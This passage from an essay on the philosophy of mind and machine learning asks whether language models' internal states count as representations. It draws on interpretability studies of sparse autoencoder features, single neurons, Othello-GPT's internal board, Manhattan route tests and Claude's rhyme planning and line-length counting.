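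Yetman replies that such a probe has still found information about truth, even if only indirectly, just as early visual cells carry information about objects by responding to patterns on the retina. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the state represents truth. If later layers use the other property, calling the state a representation of truth would predict the wrong behaviour on negated sentences.

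On the weakest concept of representation in *Use and usability* (2026), any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. All of these findings would meet that standard. Researchers who require more now treat a probe's accuracy as a first step. *Probes and Validity* ranks a property that is merely decodable below one that passes a control task, and both below one whose direction in activation space changes the model's behaviour when edited.

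### What amplifying a feature shows

The best-known edit of this kind dates from 2024, when researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature became active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoders had learned only from text.

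Yetman reports that the researchers then amplified the bridge feature to ten times its original strength, which made Claude bring up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even say that it was the bridge. Claude normally answered "physics" when asked for the most interesting science, but it answered "neuroscience" when the researchers amplified a feature for brain science. Yetman thinks these features appear to meet all four of his conditions.

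The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to pictures and to different languages, so it isn't a detector for one string of letters. It also isn't just a trigger for the bridge's name, because amplifying it made Claude work the bridge into answers on other subjects. But amplification raises the feature to an unnatural strength, so it doesn't show what the feature contributes at its ordinary strength, which is what Harding's test of use requires. A better experiment would remove the feature when someone asks which bridge crosses the entrance to San Francisco Bay, and check whether the answer gets worse while answers about other bridges stay the same. If nothing changed, this wouldn't prove that the feature was idle, because, as Yetman points out, another part of the network might be enough to produce the same answer.

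One striking feature is also weak evidence about the others. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on many concepts, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Methods such as difference-in-means were best at detection. Difference-in-means defines a concept's direction as the average activation vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any change to the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

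Wu and colleagues gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, being fluent and following the instruction. A low rating on any of these pulled down the overall score. At layer 20 of the larger model, prompting scored 1.075, difference-in-means 0.322 and sparse autoencoders 0.191.

These results show that someone who names an autoencoder's feature after the texts that activate it may be wrong about what the feature detects, and more often about what it does. They aren't evidence that Gemma lacks representations of the concepts, because a sparse autoencoder is a separate network, and its features may divide up the model's activations differently than the model's later layers do. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies to *AxBench* that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

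### Features that detect and features that trigger

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) suggests that the poor steering results arose because researchers had been choosing features by what activates them, which may be quite different from what the features cause. The paper gives each feature one score for what activates it and another for what it causes.

Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the feature would make most likely if its direction went straight to the model's output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For example, a feature that activates on "primary" and also makes "primary" more likely gets a high input score.

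For the output score, Arad and colleagues strengthen the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They take the token on the list that the model now ranks highest, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where r is the token's rank, |V| the size of the model's vocabulary and p the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature strengthened minus P without it. If strengthening a feature for hair makes "hair" the most likely next word, with a probability of 80%, the score is close to 0.8.

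The sample contained 100 features from each layer of the two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Most features had at least one score near zero, and only a few scored high on both.

For example, a feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.822 for "primary" and an output score near zero. At moderate strength it had little useful effect on the text, and at high strength the model repeated "school". A feature in layer 22, by contrast, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808 for "hair". At a suitable strength, it made the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

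"Detector" and "trigger" seem fair descriptions of the main roles of the first and second features, but the scores measure something narrower. The hair feature's input score of 0 means that the tokens that activate it aren't words for hair. They might well be words that often come just before "hair", so the feature could be a detector of contexts in which "hair" is likely to come next.

The "primary" feature is more interesting for Ramsey's question. Its output score is low because strengthening it makes the model write "school" rather than "primary". But "school" is the word one would expect if the later layers treated the last word as "primary". The few features with high input and output scores behave similarly. One that fires on "contact" makes the model write "lenses", and one that fires on "mission" makes it write "statement". Later layers seem to use such a state as information about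 the preceding word, which is closer to Harding's second condition than producing the word itself would be. A low output score is therefore weak evidence that later layers don't use a feature.

Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures. A state about the subject of a passage might be useful in roughly these layers, since it would respond to many different words and affect many others. Scores that compare one list of tokens with another would miss such a state.

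Choosing features by output score improved steering. On the *AxBench* measure, features with an output score of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 at layer 20, nearly three times the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Part of the gain comes from the replication, because Arad and colleagues got 0.293 without any selection. The higher average also covers fewer concepts, since each concept came with one particular feature and was dropped if that feature was discarded. Prompting still scored about twice as high. Even so, the improvement over their own unselected result supports Arad and colleagues' main point. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour aren't the most effective for producing it.

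### Single neurons with one main job

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons in language models seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges this. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

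Some neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated but turn out to be connected. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fires on the Titanic and on passages that seem unrelated to it, but in many of those the next word is "boat". An automated tool missed this because it used only the words before the neuron fired.

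In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) classified each neuron in another Qwen model by its role, tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Lehky and Sejnowski recommended this approach, arguing that a unit's function also depends on its outgoing connections. Most neurons had a single role, or one that clearly mattered more than the rest. They then wrote a short description of each neuron and tested it. A judge that saw only the description could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When they switched a neuron off and substituted activity simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

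They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each piece of text raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So even if each neuron has a short description, an explanation of a single prediction may have to mention many neurons.

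Anthropic researchers reached a similar view of single neurons by looking at what the neurons output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

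Rupert imagined a unit that covaried with his acquaintance John and contributed to several actions towards him. The Llama neuron has one clear function, but that function seems to be to help produce a word, whoever or whatever the word refers to. On this evidence it is a trigger and doesn't represent a person. Nor should it be called confused because the word can refer to both an apostle and a password cracker, which share only that word.

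Finding that a neuron has one main job therefore doesn't show that the job is representational. A firing pin has exactly one job and represents nothing, and states that can be used flexibly are better candidates for representation. The findings still matter to Ramsey's challenge because they make it practical to say what a neuron does. If neurons had no stable roles, we could hardly ask whether those roles were representational.

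Researchers can also test roles by intervention. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task, and they could steer neurons linked to particular steps of reasoning. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons both by what made them fire and by what they contributed to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. Researchers can thus use a neuron both to detect harmful text and to steer a model. Harding's test of use could help to establish whether the model itself uses the neuron's activity as information about harm.

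### When a wrong response is a mistake

Suppose a model reads "She put down her hot dog and reached for the", and the dog unit fires. Later layers give "leash" a probability of 30% and "mustard" 10%. The actual next word is "mustard". An experimenter then sets the unit to its usual level for passages without dogs, changing nothing else, and the probability of "mustard" rises to 45%. By Harding's test, the unit misrepresented the passage as being about a dog.

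Ramsey could describe the same events without attributing a mistake to the unit. The words "hot dog" activated the unit, the unit raised the probability of "leash", and the prediction was poor.

One could even say that the unit represents "dog or hot dog" and therefore did not fire wrongly. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* discusses a similar case, in which a network's activation vector for horses also responds to a cow at night. A vector that stands for one thing but sometimes fires by mistake will look as if it stands for several, so a researcher who labels features by what activates them will record the network's errors as extra meanings.

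The dialogue considers an answer like Dretske's that treats the response to the cow as a malfunction. Similarly, training connected the dog unit to "leash" because the connection helped the model predict text in passages about dogs. Passages about hot dogs didn't contribute to that success, which is a reason to exclude hot dogs from the unit's content.

A reader of the dialogue suggests a different answer, which doesn't depend on history. The network's response to the cow is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, such as a confident prediction that a horse will be visible when someone turns on a light. If the network instead gave equal chances to a brown coat and a black-and-white one, "horse or cow at night" might accurately describe what the vector means.

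This suggests a test for the dog unit that Harding's experiment leaves out. When the unit fires, the passage is about dogs 67% of the time. Suppose "leash" comes next in 3% of the dog passages that activate the unit, and never in the others. Then "leash" should get a probability of 2% when the unit fires. If the later layers give it 2%, they are using the unit's activity as evidence of dogs, whereas 3% would mean they respond as if every passage that activates the unit were about dogs. Even in the first case, correcting the unit on a passage without dogs would improve the prediction. Harding's test would therefore report a misrepresentation when the model had only made a reasonable guess, because the test can't distinguish an error from justified uncertainty.

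Judging the unit only by its predictions also has problems. A passage about a dog may have a surprising next word, and then the prediction is bad although the unit was right. Moreover, a language model's task is to predict text, so it succeeds if it predicts "flat" in a text that argues the earth is flat. The hot dog case could therefore show at most that the unit is wrong about the subject of the passage.

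The unit's role in the rest of the model gives a better reason to speak of a mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a hypothetical network that must determine whether two inputs are the same and then uses the answer to produce a label. If an internal state wrongly marks two different inputs as the same, that error may help explain why the network gives the wrong label. The explanation works because the later steps would be correct if the inputs were identical.

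The same applies to the dog unit if it has several uses. After "hot dog", it might raise the probability of "leash" in one sentence, "vet" in another and "barked" in a third. These predictions would all make sense if the passage were about a dog, but not if it were about a dog or a sausage. The false assumption that the passage is about a dog would explain all three errors, and an experimenter could use it to predict others. If the unit raised only "leash" in every sentence, its connection to "leash" would already explain everything the assumption could.

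## Whether language models use internal models or collections of detectors

A dog unit with several uses still falls far short of Ramsey's toy car, in which one groove stands in for a whole road. To look for something comparable inside a language model, researchers need a subject where they can check every detail. Board games work well because each sequence of moves leads to exactly one position, which researchers can compare with the network's activations. A network that predicts moves well may use an internal stand-in for the position, or it may contain only many detectors, each of which responds to a fragment of the game and makes a few moves more likely.

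### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens at C5, for example, the white disc at D5 lies between C5 and a black disc at E5, so it turns black. The written record of this move is "C5", which leaves out the change at D5.

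In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on records of Othello games. It has the same design as a language model, but its vocabulary consists of 60 moves. They trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play, without giving it the rules or the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained only on games that did not open at C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of just 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the network's performance.

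Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

A probe this powerful might itself compute the board from traces of the moves. So Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, and checked which moves the network then predicted. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors, measured against the legal moves on the edited board, from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are the most telling because no game in the training data could have included such a board.

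Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code by labelling discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent. A black disc that isn't flipped is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. With these labels, linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white. To edit a square, Nanda and colleagues only had to add its "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. This reduced the average number of errors from about 2.7 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one.

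The choice of labels also affects how strong the evidence from probes is. *How High Is 0.6?*, a 2026 paper on the limits of probing, compares the probes' accuracy with that of simply assuming that each disc keeps its original colour. The paper's figures imply that this guess would be right for about 80% of squares with black and white labels. A linear probe for black and white did worse, scoring 74.5%. But the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the corresponding guess and a perfect score. So the relative code provides the strongest evidence that the network keeps track of captures.

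*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they all learned the layout of the board.

Othello-GPT's internal board resembles the representations Ramsey accepts in a calculating machine, where one component passes its result to another. Earlier layers work out the state of each square, and later layers use it to find the legal moves. We can't understand the later layers as finding legal moves unless we take their inputs to stand for the states of squares. Editing the state of one square also changes many predictions to fit the edited board, which editing a trigger for a single move wouldn't do.

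### Local rules before and after the board

Some researchers have nevertheless described Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb with no general procedure behind them. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, give an example from earlier work. One neuron activates if the last move was A4 and B4 and C4 hold discs, and shifts the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who moved. This shift can be wrong, because the move captures discs along that line only if the line ends in another of that player's discs.

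Singh and colleagues measured how common such neurons are by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts its activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether D1 holds an opposing disc. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

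They also removed only the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal of three squares that makes a certain move legal. When that pattern made a move outside the centre of the board legal, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in 8% of cases.

Each of these neurons is a detector, and many are almost triggers for a single move. But they detect patterns of discs on the board, which the record of moves doesn't contain, so they depend on what earlier layers have computed about the squares. Finding local rules therefore doesn't show that the network lacks an internal board, since some of the rules help compute the state of the squares and others use it. Whether the network has an internal board depends on what later layers do with these states, not on how neatly earlier layers compute them.

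The local rules do make it doubtful that this board works like a map. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found some map-like structure. An ordinary set of linear probes has 192 separate directions, three for each square. Lee and colleagues instead gave their probe one vector $r_s$ for each square, one vector $f_c$ for each state ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), and a matrix B that it computes from the activations. The score for square s being in state c is

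$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

This probe read the board with 99% accuracy, using 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. The vectors for the squares also reflected the board's arrangement in rows and columns.

This doesn't show that the network uses the arrangement. Edits based on the new probe and edits based on the ordinary one both worked almost perfectly, so they don't favour either description. Each rule-based neuron also seems to respond to its own particular squares. If an experimenter swapped the codes for two squares and adjusted the weights into every later neuron to match, the neurons would detect the same patterns as before, and the network would predict the same moves. On this evidence, the network uses the state of each square but relies on its weights, rather than the arrangement, for information about which squares lie in a line.

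The switches do seem to be a general-purpose code for positions. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on pairs of games. One pair was ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Directions found for ordinary Othello edited the board in the variant almost as well as the variant's own directions.

In another pair, the new game was Othello with the names of the squares shuffled. The directions for the two games looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After Chawla and colleagues found the rotation that best aligned them, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. When they fed in ordinary games and rotated the activations at any one layer except the last, the network predicted the right moves for the shuffled game.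 So the states had the same relations to one another in both games, which would be surprising if they were tied to the names of particular moves.

Othello-GPT appears to use both its internal representation of the board and some shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler methods may work by then, because an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move. But editing the represented board still changed late moves correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors.

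In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. Growing reliance on shortcuts is one possible explanation. When they put illegal moves into the game record, they could use probes on the activations to detect whether a move broke the rules, and whether it used an occupied square, trapped no discs or was legal only for the other player. They leave to future work whether these differences affect the network's predictions.

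### Good directions without a good map

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of an internal model of the board than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, although it contains no information about the position.

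Vafa and colleagues propose a stricter test. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, the same continuations are legal after both, so a network that predicts moves from the board position should accept the same continuations after both. They sampled 30 continuations for each pair of sequences. A pair failed if, for at least one continuation, the network gave every move a probability above 1% after one sequence but not after the other.

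Othello-GPT passed this test for 98% of boards. Li and colleagues also trained a version on human championship games, and it failed for nearly every board, even though their probe had decoded more than 90% of the squares from its activations. A researcher who relied on the probe would have concluded that both networks had learned the board fairly well.

Part of the failure may have an innocent explanation, because the order of moves in a championship game can reveal something about the players, and therefore about what they will do next, even when the board is the same. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of each network's moves with other legal moves chosen at random, the championship network completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, while the network trained on random games completed 97%. Players' styles don't explain this result, since no style makes an illegal move likely.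 The championship network seems to depend on familiar sequences, at least when it has to continue from an unusual position.

The same study trained networks on routes through Manhattan, based on taxi journeys. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same place, the network accepted the same continuations after both only 10% of the time. When random detours replaced 10% of its turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%.

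A network trained on random walks performed much better with detours. It produced valid routes every time at a detour rate of 10%, and 74% of the time at a rate of 75%. But it passed the test of matching continuations in only half of cases, and the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes included streets running in impossible directions.

The network trained on shortest routes resembles a rat whose place cells fire in the right places but have the wrong links between them. It contains information about its location but doesn't reliably use the connections between places to find another route. These tests measure only a network's outputs, so they can't rule out a partial map that other processes override. They do show that reading locations from a network and getting good directions from it aren't enough to establish that it contains a map.

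In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took a network that had learned to predict the orbits of planets almost perfectly and trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. The formula that best fitted its answers was different for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. This result alone doesn't show that the network had no internal stand-in for the planets, since Kepler also predicted orbits without knowing Newton's law.

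Vafa and colleagues also gave Othello boards arbitrary labels of 0 or 1 and trained networks on a small number of examples. A network that based its new learning on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. A network of the same general type as Othello-GPT did so 70.3% of the time, no better than the 70.8% for one with no previous training on Othello. When they trained a network to output whole boards, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They conclude that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

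This is good evidence against a general-purpose model of Othello in those networks. It is weaker evidence against one in Li's original network, because that network's top prediction was almost always legal, while the top predictions of the networks in this study were legal about 90% of the time. The study also tests how a state influences later learning, which can be small even if the state stands in for a square when the network predicts moves. In terms of flexible use, such an internal board has many effects within one task but may not be available for others.

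### Texas and a planned rhyme

Networks trained on one game are much simpler than commercial language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how features affect one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The prompt didn't mention Texas, but the researchers found that the features for Dallas acted through features for Texas to make "Austin" more likely. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

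The experiment shows that the model goes through an intermediate step and hasn't simply stored "Austin" as the response to this question. It is less clear that the step is a representation. A firing pin also comes between a cause and an effect, and swapping one relay for another would also be expected to change the result. The Texas features do more than a simple relay, since they combine with features for the idea of a capital. A better test would make the same swap in questions about the state's governor, largest city and neighbours. If all the answers changed from those for Texas to those for California, the features would have the several uses that Rupert described for his John unit.

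This is also not a clear case of offline use. The word "Texas" is absent from the prompt, but "Dallas" is a reliable sign of Texas, as ultrasound is a reliable sign of a bat. The person in Rome who counts the windows of her New York apartment has no such sign in front of her.

The same researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green".

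The rabbit features affect both the last word of the line and the words leading up to it. One could describe them as detectors that respond to the end of a line rhyming with "rabbit", or as an early trigger that makes "rabbit" likely several words later. Both descriptions are partly right, but neither explains why the model produced a sensible line each time, with different words leading up to the new ending.

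This is closer to offline use, because the model uses a state for a word that isn't yet in the text. Unlike a memory of a kitchen, the state helps bring about the thing it stands for. If the state has content, part of it is an instruction, something like "end this line with 'rabbit'". The model then makes an error if it fails to carry out the instruction, not if "rabbit" is absent when the features become active.

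### How a model keeps track of line length

Many documents limit the width of their lines, so a model that predicts their text also has to predict the line breaks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Suppose that lines can have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. A space and "tin" would bring it to 46, so the word fits. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model can't see the page, and it receives words and parts of words as numbered tokens that don't indicate their length.

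Gurnee and colleagues found ten features whose activity depends on how many characters the line already has. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. They compare these features to place cells, because each covers its own range and the ranges overlap. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation.

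Two interventions show that the model uses this count. Removing the dimensions that contain the curve made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

The model computes how much room is left by comparing the current character count with the width of earlier lines. It does this with attention heads, components that compare activation vectors at different positions in the text. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve for one quantity to line up with the curve for the other at a fixed offset, so that the two vectors match best when a certain number of characters remain.

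A simplified version with circles shows how this works. Suppose that each character corresponds to 6°, so a count of 42 is at 252° and a line width of 50 is at 300°. A head that rotates the count by 48° is looking for a difference of eight characters. If i is the count and k the line width, the match is

$$\cos\big(6^\circ \times (i + 8 - k)\big)$$

This equals 1, its maximum, at 42 characters and about 0.31 at 30 characters. The same rotation works for other widths because it depends only on the difference between i and k. In the real model, several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

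This mechanism uses relations among the model's states, unlike the board in Othello-GPT. If an experimenter swapped the vectors for 42 and 20 characters, each would still correlate perfectly with its own count, but at 20 characters the head would respond as though only eight remained. A different rotation couldn't fix this, because one rotation has to work for every count. So the head depends on the order of the counts along the curve, and if that order didn't match the order of positions in a line, the model would break lines in the wrong places. Gurnee and colleagues' substitutions moved the count along the curve without scrambling the order, so this conclusion is inferred from the mechanism they describe, but researchers could test it directly.

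The model combines the current position with the line width to get the remaining distance, so its mechanism closely resembles Shea's device for finding a power source. Ramsey should also accept the curve as a representation by the standard he applies to the groove in his toy car.

Line breaking also helps to decide whether features for a planned word are only triggers for writing it. In the "aluminum" example, the planned word is too long for the remaining space, and its features combine with the estimate of that space to make a line break more likely. If the features were only triggers, they should make the model write "aluminum" instead.

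The model's count can also be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues found sequences of characters, which they call "visual illusions", that interfere with the attention heads and disrupt the model's estimate of position. The resulting miscounts can reasonably be called errors, because later steps would put the line break in the right place if the estimate were correct.

### Whether the content concerns the world

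It is easy to see how a network trained on text could represent a line's length, because length is a property of the text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and B.A. Levinstein (2024) argue that language models can also represent things like Dallas and Texas, which are places. They take five conditions from different theories of representation: an internal state should carry information, affect behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, share a structure with what it represents and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, and use Othello-GPT as a central example.

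In the dispute with Ramsey, structure and reasoning matter more than the other conditions, because even a firing pin carries information, affects what happens, and was selected by a designer. But some of the evidence for structure shows only that it exists. For instance, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, whose work Goldstein and Levinstein cite, could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2. The Manhattan experiments show why one should also ask whether a model uses such a map.

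Their better example is a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network learned to place numbers around a circle and add their angles. At first it memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it had learned the general method. It uses the arrangement of its states to calculate the answer, as in line counting.

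Goldstein and Levinstein use this case against sceptics who say that language models only memorise. They also reply to two other objections:

- Some sceptics say that a model trained on text has no contact with the world. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text affects the model's states. They add that representation doesn't always require the thing represented to be a cause. A barometer can represent a coming storm, although the storm doesn't cause the reading.
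- Others say that a model trained to predict words has no reason to represent anything else. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict words, as when a model has to continue a physics textbook.

These replies answer objections to the claim that the model's internal states are representations, but they don't show that the claim is true. A causal chain also connects a shattered window to the rock that broke it, yet the window doesn't represent the rock. And because the chain from Texas to the model passes through the word "Texas", it doesn't settle whether the model's internal state is about the place or the word.

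In *Can Structural Correspondences Ground Real World Representational Content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iwan Williams argues that a match between a model's states and the world makes those states representations of the world only if the model exploits the match in a way that explains its success at some task. This creates a difficulty for the claim that language models represent the world, since their tasks seem to concern only text.

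Shea's requirement that a correlation explain success without an extra step increases the difficulty. Training strengthened the link from Texas to "Austin" because people had written "Austin" in such passages. The fact that Austin is the capital mattered only because people usually get it right. A pattern in the text therefore explains the model's success directly, while Texas itself explains it only through that pattern. Later training could change this if it rewarded answers for being true, for example after someone checked them against the facts.

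A defender of real-world content could reply that the pattern in the text may have no simpler description than one that mentions Texas. People refer to Texas in many languages and through its cities, history and sports teams. If a feature responds to all of these references and helps with many kinds of question, the passages that activate it may have little in common except Texas. Shea thinks a list of local causes would miss this kind of pattern. The strength of this reply depends on how many uses a given feature has, so researchers would have to check case by case.

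Othello-GPT avoids much of the problem because its states can represent the position in a game without representing a physical board. A program generated its training games, so nobody had to play them on a board. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the rules of Othello work like a grammar, and that it isn't clear whether learning them shows that a model can represent physical processes.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, reject the assumption that meaning must start with a relation between words and things. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism, according to which a sentence's meaning comes from its role in inference and from the norms language users hold one another to. They argue that language models generate meaning without referring to representations of an external world. They also propose that truth for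 such models is a matter of consensus, partly because companies train them on people's ratings of their answers. They admit that Brandom's theory fits awkwardly with how neural networks process language, and that their claims need more empirical support.

This is mainly a theory of what sentences mean, and it doesn't conflict with finding an internal board or a count of characters. Arai and Tsugawa say that the design of these networks allows a model to "represent syntactic structures, categorical hierarchies, and concepts". An inferentialist could explain the content of the Texas features by their role in inference, since they connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin. On that view, a state would get its content from having many uses. A feature that only made one word more likely would have hardly any inferential role, and so hardly any content.
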